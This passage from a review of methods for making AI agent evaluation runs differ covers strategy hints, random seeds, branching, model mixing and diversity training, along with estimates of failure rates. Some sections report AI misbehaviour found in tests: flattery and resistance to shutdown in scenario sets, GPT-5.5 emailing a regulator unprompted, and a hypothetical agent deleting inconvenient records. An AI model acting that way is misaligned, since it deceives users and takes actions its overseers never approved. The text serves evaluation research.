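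Four of the five models gained between 5 and 7 points. Murali and colleagues suggest that the smallest model gained less because it couldn't make good use of an unusual starting query. On three tests that required live web searches, the three larger models gained between 1 and 7 points. All five models are small by current standards, so the gains could differ for the models companies now use as agents.

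Raising the temperature helped less than using DivInit. Murali and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B without DivInit at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Its pass@4 tended to rise with temperature but levelled off below the score it reached with DivInit at a temperature of 1.

They also tested which part of the method mattered. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on GAIA:

| How the four first queries were chosen | pass@4 |
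|---|---|
| Four separate draws | 26.0 |
| A list of four, all used | 26.5 |
| Four at random from a list of 16 | 27.2 |
| The four most different from a list of 16 | 30.2 to 34.0 |

The last row is a range because Murali and colleagues report three different scores for the same settings. The test has only 103 questions, so each is worth about a point, and differences of two or three points are uncertain. But HotpotQA, with 500 questions, shows the same pattern. Qwen3-8B scored 50.4 with separate draws, 50.6 with a list of four, and between 54.0 and 57.0 when the program chose from a longer list.

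In these experiments, the improvement came from asking for more candidates than necessary and keeping the most different ones. Asking for a list was not enough on its own. Murali and colleagues don't report how much the queries in the list of four differed, so they may have been the four most obvious queries. The diversity planner uses every item on its list, so it might also benefit from a longer list and a selection step.

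Choosing the most unusual candidates could also favour bad ones, but it didn't seem to in these tests. Setting λ to 0.5 or 0.75, which favours queries closer to the question, lowered the GAIA score from 34.0 to between 30 and 31. Murali and colleagues conclude that the candidates were already relevant. The same may not be true of a list of complete strategies, where the item least like the others could be a serious mistake.

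A varied set of runs can also succeed when most of them do badly. One GAIA question asked how many of Nature's articles from 2020 would be wrong about statistical significance if their average p-value were 0.04. Each of the four ordinary runs either got stuck searching for the number of articles or miscalculated. With DivInit, one run began by searching for examples of false claims of significance, later found that there were 1,002 articles, and gave the expected answer of 41. The other three DivInit runs didn't produce a usable answer.

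A user who needs one answer must still choose from the four. When another program combined the four runs into one answer, DivInit raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on the five document tests by 3.7 points, about half the gain in pass@4.

In another example, ordinary runs succeeded and DivInit failed. The question asked for a location in a Doctor Who episode exactly as it appears in the script. Murali and colleagues report that three of the four DivInit runs found the script. Two of these answered with the episode's title, and the third wrote "The Castle" where the expected answer was "THE CASTLE". The failure therefore seems to have come from how the runs used what they found, not from their first queries, though Murali and colleagues say that the varied queries led to pages about the episode instead of the script.

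### Whether the first difference lasts

Starting runs differently is of little use if they soon return to the same path. To test whether they do, Murali and colleagues compared the queries of different runs over all turns. Questions with more varied first queries also had more varied queries overall, with a correlation of 0.42 for ordinary runs and 0.35 for DivInit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the overall measure includes the first queries, so the two would be correlated even if the later queries were unrelated to the first.

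Murali and colleagues also tried choosing varied queries in later turns. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many fields, Qwen3-8B scored 13.9% when DivInit changed only the first query and between 11.1% and 13.5% when it also changed later ones. So the first query was the most useful to vary, at least for search agents, whose first results strongly influence what they look for next. They didn't test agents that write code or use other tools.

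### Whether agents follow their hints

*StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains agents by reinforcement learning. The model writes a strategy at the start of each run, and the scaffold repeats it in the prompt at every step. Training compares how well different strategies work, so the model learns little from strategies that are almost the same. Xue and colleagues found that the model wrote very similar strategies even at a raised temperature.

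Xue and colleagues therefore generate 32 candidate strategies for each task and keep four. Their selection rule is similar to DivInit's, but it compares embeddings instead of shared words and starts with the candidate closest to the average, so that at least one strategy is typical. The agent then makes eight runs with each of the four strategies. They also penalise any step that neither follows the strategy nor brings the agent closer to finishing the task.

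They tested these two techniques with a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates after training, in percent.

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies only | 79.0 | 64.0 |
| With selection of different strategies | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| With the penalty | 81.9 | 66.7 |
| With both | 88.6 | 73.4 |

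Selection alone helped a lot in the household tasks but hardly at all in WebShop. With the penalty in place, WebShop success was 66.7% with four candidates, 56.6% with eight, 69.1% with 16 and 73.4% with 32. This contradicts Xue and colleagues' claim that performance rises steadily with the number of candidates. The drop at eight suggests that training results vary considerably for other reasons, so the benefit of selection is also uncertain.

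An agent may also ignore its strategy. In one published WebShop run, the strategy was to begin with a generic search and refine it later. The agent instead typed almost the whole request into the search box, including the price limit, bought the first product listed, and got the maximum score. A strategy can also be too vague to make a run different from others. In an ALFWorld run, the strategy for moving a box of tissues to a side table was to explore the room and find out where the box was and how to get it to the table, which almost any competent run would do.

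The training data give a rough idea of how often the agent ignores its assigned strategy. Xue and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check the agent's own judgments about which of its steps deserved the penalty. The accuracy, precision and recall they report imply that GPT-5.5 considered about 62% of steps faulty before training and about 31% after 50 rounds. Some of these steps may have been poorly executed rather than departures from the strategy, but the check also leaves out steps that ignored the strategy and still helped with the task. Larger models probably follow hints more closely than this one did, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that a run used the approach in its hint.

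An evaluator can group hinted runs by the approach each one took, without looking at the hints, and then compare the groups with the hints. If ten different hints all lead to ordinary regressions, the hints did not vary the runs. This could mean that the agent favors regression too strongly for a hint to change its approach.

Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed strategy may become restrictive if the situation changes a lot during a run. For example, an agent told to match similar patients may keep doing so even after it finds that almost no treated patient has a close match.

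### Changing a run's plan midway

*ExComm* (2026), by researchers at KAIST, Amazon and Together AI, describes a system that varies runs while they are in progress. Four agents work on the same problem, and each keeps a list of its planned steps. After every step, a separate module reads all four plans. If two are very similar, or no agent is trying a plausible alternative, the module instructs one agent to change its plan. That agent must comply but never sees the other agents' plans.

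In one example, two agents need the largest number below 100 that is divisible by both 6 and 8. Both plan to count down from 100 and test each number. The module switches one of them to listing the multiples of 6, keeping those divisible by 8, and taking the largest. Someone comparing code would count these as two methods, but someone comparing mathematical ideas might count them as one. The module made a more substantial change on a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. All the agents planned to use coordinates, and the module switched one of them to a classical geometric argument. Only that agent solved the problem.

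Another module compares what the agents believe, investigates any disagreement, and sends the result to the agents involved. Sharing information can make runs more alike, which is one reason for the module that varies the agents' plans. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with and without the module that varies plans. It raised accuracy under majority voting from 9.3% to 14.8% on the hardest GAIA questions, and from 71.4% to 72.5% on the 2024 AIME. The AIME has 30 problems and the researchers ran it three times, so the gain there is about one extra correct answer in 90.

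It isn't clear whether the system makes runs more varied than they would be if the agents had no contact. The researchers measured how much the wording of the trajectories differed on a scale from 0 to 100. *ExComm*'s runs scored 60.5 on average, against 53.0 and 4.2 for two other systems in which agents exchange information. The researchers don't report a score for four agents without any contact. They also didn't separately test the module that changes plans, so that module may mainly restore variety that sharing information had removed.

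An evaluator also can't treat such runs as independent, because each agent's plan depends on what the others are doing. With a diversity planner, the only connection between the runs is the list their hints came from.

### Fewer ideas and fewer medals

The largest study of varied strategies looks at ideas within a single run. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 trajectories from MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions first held for people. An agent earns a medal if its solution would have ranked high enough among the human entries. The agents drafted up to five ideas, then tested and improved them. The researchers recorded the type of machine-learning model each idea involved and calculated the entropy of these choices.

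Agents with more varied ideas won more medals. The three stronger language models in the study used an average of 3.5 different types in their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for the three weaker ones. This comparison doesn't show that variety caused the success, because a stronger model may have more ideas and also write better code.

The scaffold also affected variety. When two scaffolds used the same language model, o3, just two types of model accounted for 70% of the ideas from one, while the four most common types accounted for 68% of the ideas from the other.

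To test for a causal effect, Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed the prompts of agents that ran on DeepSeek-R1. The usual prompts encourage variety in three ways. They describe the agent's earlier ideas so that it can avoid repeating them. They instruct the agent to produce a simple first idea, two of moderate complexity and two advanced ones. They also instruct it to consider a different aspect of the solution each time. The researchers removed the last two instructions and kept the descriptions of earlier ideas, but asked for similar ones.

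Agents ran with the usual prompts and with the changed prompts, ten times each on 22 competitions with each of two scaffolds. They used at most two types of model in their five ideas on 40% of the competitions with the usual prompts and 70% with the changed prompts. With the changed prompts, the share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one scaffold and 8.4 with the other.

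The researchers conclude that variety improves performance. The experiment supports this, but the new prompts changed more than variety. Without the instructions about complexity, an agent may not try advanced solutions at all, and those may be the ones that win medals. An agent told to produce similar ideas also has to stay close to its first idea, even if that idea is weak. A cleaner test would keep the instructions about complexity and change only whether the ideas have to differ.

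The experiment also only reduced variety from its usual level and never increased it. An agent that already considers three or four types of model might gain little from a fifth, especially if trying it leaves less time to improve the best one.

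## Other ways to make runs differ

A strategy hint fixes a run's approach in advance. Runs can also differ because the agent makes a random choice, faces a different situation, starts from a different point, uses a different model, or was trained with rewards for variety. Some of these methods add variety across runs without changing how the agent behaves in any one situation.

### Letting a random string decide

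Language models are bad at choosing randomly, even when the prompt gives the probabilities. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose heads 30% of the time and tails 70% of the time. Its score over 1,000 attempts exactly matched the score for choosing tails every time.

With one proposed prompt, the model first writes a random string and then calculates its choice from the string. Suppose the hospital agent numbers its five approaches from 0 to 4 and writes "k7Qx". Computers store characters as numbers, and the codes for these four are 107, 55, 81 and 120, which add up to 363. Dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 3, so the agent uses approach 3.

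This can work even if the characters aren't very random. If each character independently has an odd code 70% of the time, the sum of two codes is odd 42% of the time, and the sum of ten is odd almost exactly half the time. Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for strings whose characters depend on each other, if the model uses a suitable formula to turn the string into a number.

For unequal probabilities, the agent can divide by 100 and assign remainders 0 to 69 to the regression, 70 to 84 to matching, and so on. In these cases the model DeepSeek-R1 often switched from a plain sum to a rolling hash, which also depends on the order of the characters.

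Misaki and Akiba measured the mismatch between the requested and actual frequencies on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. When DeepSeek-R1 had to choose evenly among rock, paper and scissors, the random string reduced the mismatch from 0.106 to 0.005. A standard random-number generator scored 0.003 rather than 0 because 100 choices rarely split perfectly.

The method also helped with open-ended requests. On NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are, DeepSeek-R1 answered each question eight times. It gave an average of 4.7 distinct answers with a plain request for diversity, 5.6 at a higher temperature, and 6.2 with the random string. The higher temperature had a slightly better utility score than the random string, 6.03 against 5.92. For most questions, the model listed possible answers and used the string to pick one. For creative requests, it more often wrote a template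 and used different parts of the string to fill in the details.

An agent could choose its approach in the same way, with some extra reasoning, but these experiments tested only single answers. The string can select only from approaches the model generates. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters sometimes get the calculation wrong, and a larger model may use only the string's first character, which is often the same across runs.

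### Randomness that repeats

The string must also differ from run to run. At temperature 0, an agent would usually write the same string every time, and it can also repeat strings at higher temperatures.

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested agents on measuring how well medical prediction models resist attack. One attack is used to infer which patients' records a model was trained on, and its result depends slightly on a random seed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited each of six prediction models three times and always chose 42, a number programmers often use in examples, as the seed. Its three security scores for each model were identical. GPT-4.1 usually chose 42 but occasionally used another seed, and its scores for one prediction model had a standard deviation of 0.35 points out of 100.

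Claude's runs sometimes took different numbers of steps, but they all used the random seed 42, so their identical scores don't show how precise those scores are. The reference solution also used seed 42, which may have brought the agent's scores closer to the reference than another seed would have. An evaluator can avoid both problems by giving each run its own seed.

Agents can also share a source of randomness without knowing it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* reports an informal experiment from November 2026, in which 320 separate copies of one Claude model answered a few simple questions. The copies were in groups of forty, and each group had different instructions. These are the results when they had to name a number from 1 to 100:

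| Instruction | Most common answer | Different numbers among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 37, from all 40 | 1 |
| Give an answer that few others will give | 60, from 18 | 14 |
| The same, with a warning that all copies have the same surroundings | 58 and 86, from 9 each | 14 |
| The same, with a private token for each copy | None from more than 2 | 32 |
| The same, with permission to use tools | None from more than 4 | 33 |

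Forty rolls of a hundred-sided die would give 33 different numbers on average. In the second group, many copies looked for something random in their surroundings, found a session identifier, and calculated a number from it. But all forty had the same identifier, which is why so many of them arrived at 60. Two copies from this group gave the same answer about 22% of the time, compared with 1% for two rolls of the die.

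Warning agents about their shared surroundings didn't help much, but giving each one a private token did. An evaluator who wants agents to choose randomly should put a different random string in each prompt or let the agents run a random-number generator. Misaki and Akiba found that external strings also worked, although they did slightly worse than strings the model wrote itself when the options had unequal probabilities.

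### Variety in the test and variety in the agent

Evaluators can also change what the agent encounters. For the hospital agent, one run might include a user who hopes the drug works, another a table with missing discharge dates, and a third a request to finish quickly. These runs will probably differ from each other more than twenty runs of one prompt would, even if the agent always does the same thing in a given situation.

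Suppose an evaluator runs the agent once in each of 20 situations, and it deletes the longest stays in ten of them. The agent might always delete them in those ten situations and never in the others, or it might delete them half the time in every situation. The evaluator needs a second run in each situation to tell which. The two runs would match in all 20 situations in the first case, but in only about ten in the second.

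In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) similarly distinguish between the diversity of users and the consistency of the agent. They tested customer-service agents on τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer. Simulated customers tend to be cooperative, so ordinary runs seldom include the unusual replies that cause some failures. In one conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a flight but couldn't prove they had insurance, and the agent correctly didn't cancel it. When the researchers changed the customer's reply to include an insurance confirmation number, the agent cancelled the flight, although the airline's records showed no insurance.

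Varying the customer can also create false failures. A language model checked over 700 conversations and flagged about 25% of the changed replies as inconsistent with the customer's assigned goal, compared with 28% of the original replies. The changes didn't make this problem worse, but some failures in both groups may have been caused by the simulated customer.

Other tools generate whole scenarios. Anthropic's Petri puts a model through varied conversations with simulated users and tools. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes meant to make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Bloom, also from Anthropic, generates a set of tests for one behaviour the user describes, and its report includes a measure of the set's diversity. A set of tests can be diverse even if the agent responds to all of them in the same way.

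Generated scenarios still need checking. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, used Bloom, Petri and their own writing to produce 904 scenarios that test for 37 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery and resistance to being shut down. People reviewed every machine-generated scenario before it went into the set. In a separate check of 100 scenarios, raters scored how likely each was to occur in real use, and the average was 3.9 out of 5. Petrova and Burden attribute part of the shortfall to scenarios that involve deliberate attacks, which most users wouldn't attempt.

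Some of these scenarios include follow-up messages that the model receives only if its first response shows a weakness. Two runs of the same scenario can therefore contain different tests, so a difference late in the conversation may come from the follow-up messages rather than a new choice by the agent.

### Restarting from a saved point

Many runs of the same task begin alike, so repeating the beginning wastes money. An evaluator can instead save the state of a run partway through and start several new runs, or branches, from there. The saved state has to include the agent's files and databases as well as the conversation.

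Nakash and colleagues make runs differ by replacing a customer message in their tests of customer-service agents. A language model reads a finished conversation and picks the customer message whose replacement would probably change the agent's behaviour most. Another call generates three alternatives, a program keeps the one least similar to the original message, and the conversation continues from there. The differences tended to last. Continuations from the least similar message had an average similarity of 0.74 to the original conversation, compared with 0.85 for the most similar message.

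The next table compares ways of making twelve runs per task. The first row uses twelve full runs, and each other row uses eight full runs and four branches. GPT-OSS-120B played both the agent and the customer.

| How the last four runs began | Failed runs per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 13.6 | 78 |
| From a saved point | 15.1 | 75 |
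| From a saved point, with a new customer message | 15.8 | 80 |
| From a saved point, with the most different of three new messages | 16.2 | 81 |

Branching alone found more failures for the same amount of text, but in fewer tasks than the baseline. If an agent makes a mistake before the saved point, every branch contains it, so the failure count can include the same mistake several times. The number of tasks with a failure rose above the baseline only when the customer's message also changed, so the extra coverage came from varying the test. Branching mainly reduced the amount of text each run needed.

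Branches of one run are correlated because they share a beginning. Suppose half of all beginnings lead to success 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Fresh runs of the task are independent and succeed half the time. Two branches from a randomly chosen beginning have a correlation of 0.36, by the same calculation as for runs of a randomly chosen task. Ten branches from one beginning are only as useful as 2.4 fresh runs for estimating the agent's success rate on that task. If each branch costs half as much as a full run, five fresh runs would cost the same as the ten branches and give a more precise estimate.

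The saved point also limits what can vary. If the hospital agent has already fitted a regression, every branch will contain that regression. To see other methods, the evaluator has to restart from a point before the agent chose one.

*SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) uses restarts to help coding agents fix bugs. Of the ten runs per bug, the first starts from scratch, and each later run has a 50% chance of starting from a step in an earlier one. To choose that step, the program discards runs whose fix broke existing tests, then groups the remaining steps by the files the agent had already opened. It favours groups with few steps and, within a group, steps where the agent wrote many paragraphs of reasoning. The program usually restores the files by applying saved edits, but it repeats the original commands if the agent had also installed software or changed something else outside the project.

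On SWE-Bench-Verified, restarting reduced the cost of ten runs by 11% to 17% for five combinations of model and scaffold. The share of bugs fixed rose by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, where 0.2 points is one bug. A test with bugs in nine programming languages showed a larger gain, from 31% to 38%. But restarting isn't always cheaper. In a test on 50 bugs, restarts from random steps cost $1.78 per bug, compared with $1.73 for fresh runs. The cost fell to $1.53 after the program discarded the runs that broke tests.

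The restarted runs also opened rarely visited files more often. For one bug, the description pointed to a file called message.py, and ordinary runs kept trying to fix the problem there. With restarts, the agent also looked in utils.py and found the real cause. Ding and Zhang ran two of their three models at a temperature of only 0.2, so the ordinary runs may have been unusually alike.

### Using several models

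Another option is to run the same task with different models. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) tested this on the 165 questions in one part of GAIA, using models that are now old.

| Runs | Questions with at least one correct answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 once | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 twice | 60.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 | 64.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% |
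| GPT-4.1 four times | 69.1% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.5% |

Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered about 42% of the questions correctly on their own, but adding either one helped more than adding a second run of GPT-4.1, the stronger model. Judging by the percentages, the figures for two and four runs of GPT-4.1 leave out three questions, too few to explain the advantage of using four models.

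The gain may come more from the models' different abilities than from different methods. One model might succeed where another fails because it is better at reading images, even if both follow the same plan. The OPPO team reported success rates but didn't compare trajectories.

Similarity between models limits the benefit of mixing them, as the metaphors about time in *Artificial Hivemind* illustrate. Mixing models also makes it harder to study any one agent. If four models analyse the hospital data in four ways, the evaluator still doesn't know whether any of them would ever change its method. Mixing is more useful to someone who only needs a correct answer and can recognise one.

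### Training an agent to vary

Developers can also make an agent's runs more varied by changing how they train it. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a form of reinforcement learning that runs each task eight times and reinforces the runs that do better than the group's average. They add a bonus for runs that differ from the others.

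Each of the eight runs gets its own bonus, because subtracting the group's average would cancel a bonus they all shared. In the simplest version, a run's bonus depends on its average distance from the other seven. The developer chooses how to measure distance. One measure compares how often the agent went to each location, and another compares how often it used each type of action, such as opening or cleaning something.

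The researchers tested this on ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter model. In one task, the agent had to clean a ladle and put it on the dining table. After ordinary training, the agent took the same six actions in all eight runs, picking up a ladle from the table, washing it in the sink and putting it back. After training with the bonus for different locations, it did the same in six runs and used another ladle from a countertop in the other two. All sixteen runs succeeded. The order-2 Hill number rose from 1 to 1.6.

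In a second example, the agent had to put a spray bottle in a cabinet. Seven of the eight ordinary runs took the same route. With the bonus, the runs split into groups of four, three and one, which raised the Hill number from 1.3 to 2.5. Three of these runs were one action shorter than the ordinary ones because the agent went straight to the right place. The bonus rewarded variety in locations, and the runs differed in where the agent searched for the bottle. Once it had the bottle, every run ended in the same way.

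Across 128 tasks, the ordinary agent succeeded in 91.6% of runs, and the four versions with a bonus succeeded in 86.8% to 91.6%. The bonus depends only on how unusual a run is, so failed runs can also receive it, which may explain some of the lower success rates. The researchers also tried penalising repeated words in the ordinary agent's output, but this hardly changed the variety of its locations.

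A varied agent can do better when its usual route is unavailable. Fu and colleagues chose 15 tasks that the agent could solve using objects from either of two kinds of location, then made one of them off limits. When the user prohibited a location, the ordinary agent succeeded 77% of the time and the varied one 85%. When the location was blocked, the figures were 78% and 85%. On the unchanged tasks, the varied agent did slightly worse, at 97.5% against 99.2%. These results come from one training run of each agent, so another training run could give a different gap. The researchers also sampled at temperature 0.4, which may have made the ordinary agent look more repetitive than it would at 1.

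Training a model to produce more varied runs requires access to its weights and enough computing power to train it. It also produces a different agent, so an evaluator can't use this method to learn what a company's existing agent does.

### Thirteen changes to a closed loop

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* reports less success at restoring variety. In its main setup, three copies of a model talk to each other for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no task or topic. Their vocabulary keeps growing, but the conversation soon stops moving further in meaning from where it began. Separate conversations also stay fairly close in meaning to each other.

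The researchers tried thirteen kinds of change, including different temperatures, new prompts, mixed models, more participants, random interruptions and training for diversity. None reliably produced more varied conversations that still made sense. Mixing models didn't significantly increase variety within or between conversations.

Two of the failures show how nonsense can mislead a measure based on embeddings. Raising the temperature of the model Phi-4 from 0 to 2 made its vocabulary 36 times as large, but the average distance between conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02, probably because an embedding model gives all pages of random words similar embeddings. Training for diversity raised the distance significantly, but only because each conversation got stuck repeating its own kind of nonsense.

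In these conversations, each message becomes part of the input for later ones, and no new information comes from outside. The researchers suggest that the models keep returning to whatever has already appeared most often. Separate runs of an agent don't read each other's output, so the theme of one run can't influence another. An agent also gets new information from files, searches and test results. The narrowing within these conversations therefore isn't evidence that runs will become more alike as an evaluator adds more of them.

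It may be more relevant within a single long run. The researchers saw a similar levelling-off when one model kept responding to its own earlier text, much as an agent does when it mostly rereads its own notes. They didn't test agents with tools or a task, so we don't know how much outside information would prevent the narrowing.

The comparison between separate conversations is closer to the problem of repeated runs, but it usually uses only three conversations per condition, too few to rule out a moderate improvement. None of the thirteen changes gave each conversation in a set its own topic or plan, as strategy hints do for runs.

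## What diversified runs can and cannot say about ordinary behaviour

Every method that deliberately makes runs differ also changes what the runs estimate. If an evaluator gives the hospital agent ten strategy hints and makes two runs with each, each hinted approach makes up about 10% of the set, even if the agent would rarely choose it without a hint. *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, by the researchers behind the diversity planner, acknowledges this limit.

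### What an agent can do and how often it does it

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between exploring rare events, to learn what they look like, and estimating their statistical properties, such as how often they occur. Hinted runs are suited to exploration. A single run in which the hospital agent deletes the longest stays shows that it can do so. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding an input that triggers a failure doesn't show how frequent the failure is.

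A model can be capable of behaviour that it rarely shows in ordinary use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. With greedy decoding, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 samples per request at a temperature of 1, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Even if the automatic judge made no mistakes, knowing that the model can answer a request harmfully is little help in predicting what a user will see, because the same is true of most of the requests.

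The hint also affects what a hinted run can show. If it tells the hospital agent to delete long stays, the run shows only that the agent follows the hint. The run is better evidence that the agent might delete long stays in ordinary use if the hint only recommends a method that is sensitive to extreme values and the agent then deletes them without being told to.

Kaur argues that a harm rate always depends on the evaluation as well as the model. The rate can change when evaluators change how they try to elicit the harm, how they score responses, which threat they have in mind or how they sample, even if the model stays the same.

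*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of spending extra computation in Petri, a tool in which one model tests another in simulated conversations. The first gave the testing model about eight times as many turns, spread over several branches, and kept the branch with the most concerning behaviour. The second improved each message to make the conversation look more like real use. The first method found more concerning behaviour, but its conversations were far less realistic.

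Compared with ordinary Petri tests, more realistic tests gave higher scores for concerning behaviour for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a lower score for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's score in the ordinary tests came from drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these actions under an unusual combination of circumstances that the realistic tests didn't include. Evaluators therefore can't correct for an artificial test by assuming that such tests always exaggerate misbehaviour.

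### The case for leaving runs alone

Many users want an agent to do the same thing every time. A hospital that repeats an analysis each month needs to know that a change in the result comes from the patients and not from a change of method. If the agent nearly always uses the same method, near-identical runs accurately reflect its ordinary behaviour.

Rabanser and colleagues propose measures of this kind of consistency. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in GAIA and in a corrected part of τ-bench. For a task on which a share p of the runs succeeds, outcome consistency is

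(2p − 1)²

The consistency measure equals 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if only four have the same outcome, and 0.04 if only three do. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score, so the measure is only useful alongside the success rate. With only five runs, an erratic agent also looks slightly consistent. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0 with unlimited runs, but averages 0.2 with five.

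Two other measures compare trajectories, one by how often each type of action occurs in a run and the other by the order of the actions. Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task. They used temperature 0 wherever they could set it, and warn that this may overestimate an agent's reliability at the settings where it is most accurate.

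Hints would make these measures useless. If five runs receive five different hints, a low trajectory score mostly describes the evaluator's list.

Consistency doesn't make an agent right, however. Mehta looked at 61 cases in which a model took nearly the same actions in every run on a difficult question, and the grading marked the model's answers wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those were correct answers in a different form, so the agent was still consistently wrong in about 60% of all 61 cases. An evaluator using ordinary runs would notice this only by also checking the answers.

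How much consistency an agent needs depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful to someone who reviews everything it produces, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### The case for variety

Ordinary runs measure an agent under one prompt, one model version and one set of settings, but users will change all of these. In the hospital example, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 made the agent more than 300 times as likely to delete long stays.

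Small changes in wording can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Choosing the worst of 25 exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, but a company with many users will receive many more than 25 versions of a common request.

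Agents are sensitive to wording as well. Rabanser and colleagues gave each task in five paraphrases and found that some models lost much more accuracy than others, although most handled failing tools and reordered data well. Their measure may miss some changes, because the score stays the same if a paraphrase leads the agent to use a different but equally accurate method. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) suggests that safety test results may also depend on the format of the test.

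A varied search can also give better evidence that a behaviour is absent. Suppose a search procedure finds the behaviour in 90% of attempts on an unsafe model and in 10% of attempts on an acceptable one. If one attempt finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because attempts find nothing 10% of the time on an unsafe model and 90% of the time on an acceptable one. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 harmless responses to ordinary test prompts to lower the odds by the same factor, if an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000.

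The size of this advantage depends on the gap between the two detection rates. If a procedure succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence. Kaur therefore recommends first trying the procedure on a model known to have the behaviour. For strategy hints, an evaluator could train or instruct a copy of the agent to delete inconvenient records under some conditions, then check how often the hinted runs reveal this behaviour.

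### Combining ordinary and hinted runs

An evaluator can use ordinary runs to measure how often the agent takes each approach, and hinted runs to measure how often each approach fails. If wₐ is the share of approach a in ordinary runs and fₐ is its failure rate, the overall failure rate is

F = Σₐ wₐ fₐ

Suppose an agent uses approach A in 36 of 40 ordinary runs, approach B in the other 4, and approach C in none. The evaluator also makes 100 hinted runs with each approach.

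| Approach | Share of ordinary runs | Failure rate in hinted runs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | 1.8 points |
| B | 10% | 30% | 3.0 points |
| C | 0% | 60% | 0 points |

The estimated failure rate is 4.8%. A plain average over the hinted runs would give 31%, because it counts each approach equally.

The estimate of 4.8% assumes that the agent never uses C, which 40 runs can't establish. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for C's share is the largest p at which n independent runs would still all miss C at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives

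p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, C's share could be as high as 7.5% with 40 runs (7.2% without the approximation). C would then add 0.075 × 60%, or 4.5 percentage points, to the failure rate. A and B would have slightly smaller shares, so the total failure rate would be about 8.9%, nearly twice the original estimate.

The rule applies to an approach that the evaluator named before looking at the runs. A limit that holds for ten absent approaches at once is about 5.3/n for each, or 13% here. The Good–Turing estimate is more suitable for approaches that nobody thought to list.

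B's share is also uncertain, because four occurrences in 40 runs are compatible with anything from 3% to 24%. At 24%, the estimated failure rate would be 8.7% even without C. The standard error of the 4.8% estimate is about 1.9 percentage points, which includes the uncertainty in both the shares and the failure rates of A and B. An estimate from the 40 ordinary runs alone would have a standard error of 3.4 points.

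However, the combined estimate also uses 200 hinted runs of A and B. With 240 ordinary runs, the standard error would be only 1.4 points. An evaluator who just wants the current failure rate should therefore use only ordinary runs.

Hinted runs are worth doing when the evaluator wants to know what would happen if the agent's preferences changed. Suppose a new wording of the prompt makes the agent choose A in 45% of runs, B in 5% and C in 50%. The evaluator can measure these shares with a few dozen short runs, stopping each once the approach is clear. If the failure rates stay at 2% for A, 30% for B and 60% for C, the overall rate is 0.9 + 1.5 + 30, or 32.4%. Ordinary runs of the old prompt might never have shown that C fails so often.

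### Does a hinted run behave like an ordinary one?

The combined estimate assumes that a hinted run of an approach fails as often as an ordinary run of the same approach. This could be wrong for several reasons. The hospital agent might ordinarily try matching only after a regression has given a strange result, so its ordinary matching runs would involve more difficulties than the hinted ones. A hint that lists the main steps could prevent mistakes, or it could make the agent keep using an unsuitable method that it would otherwise have abandoned.

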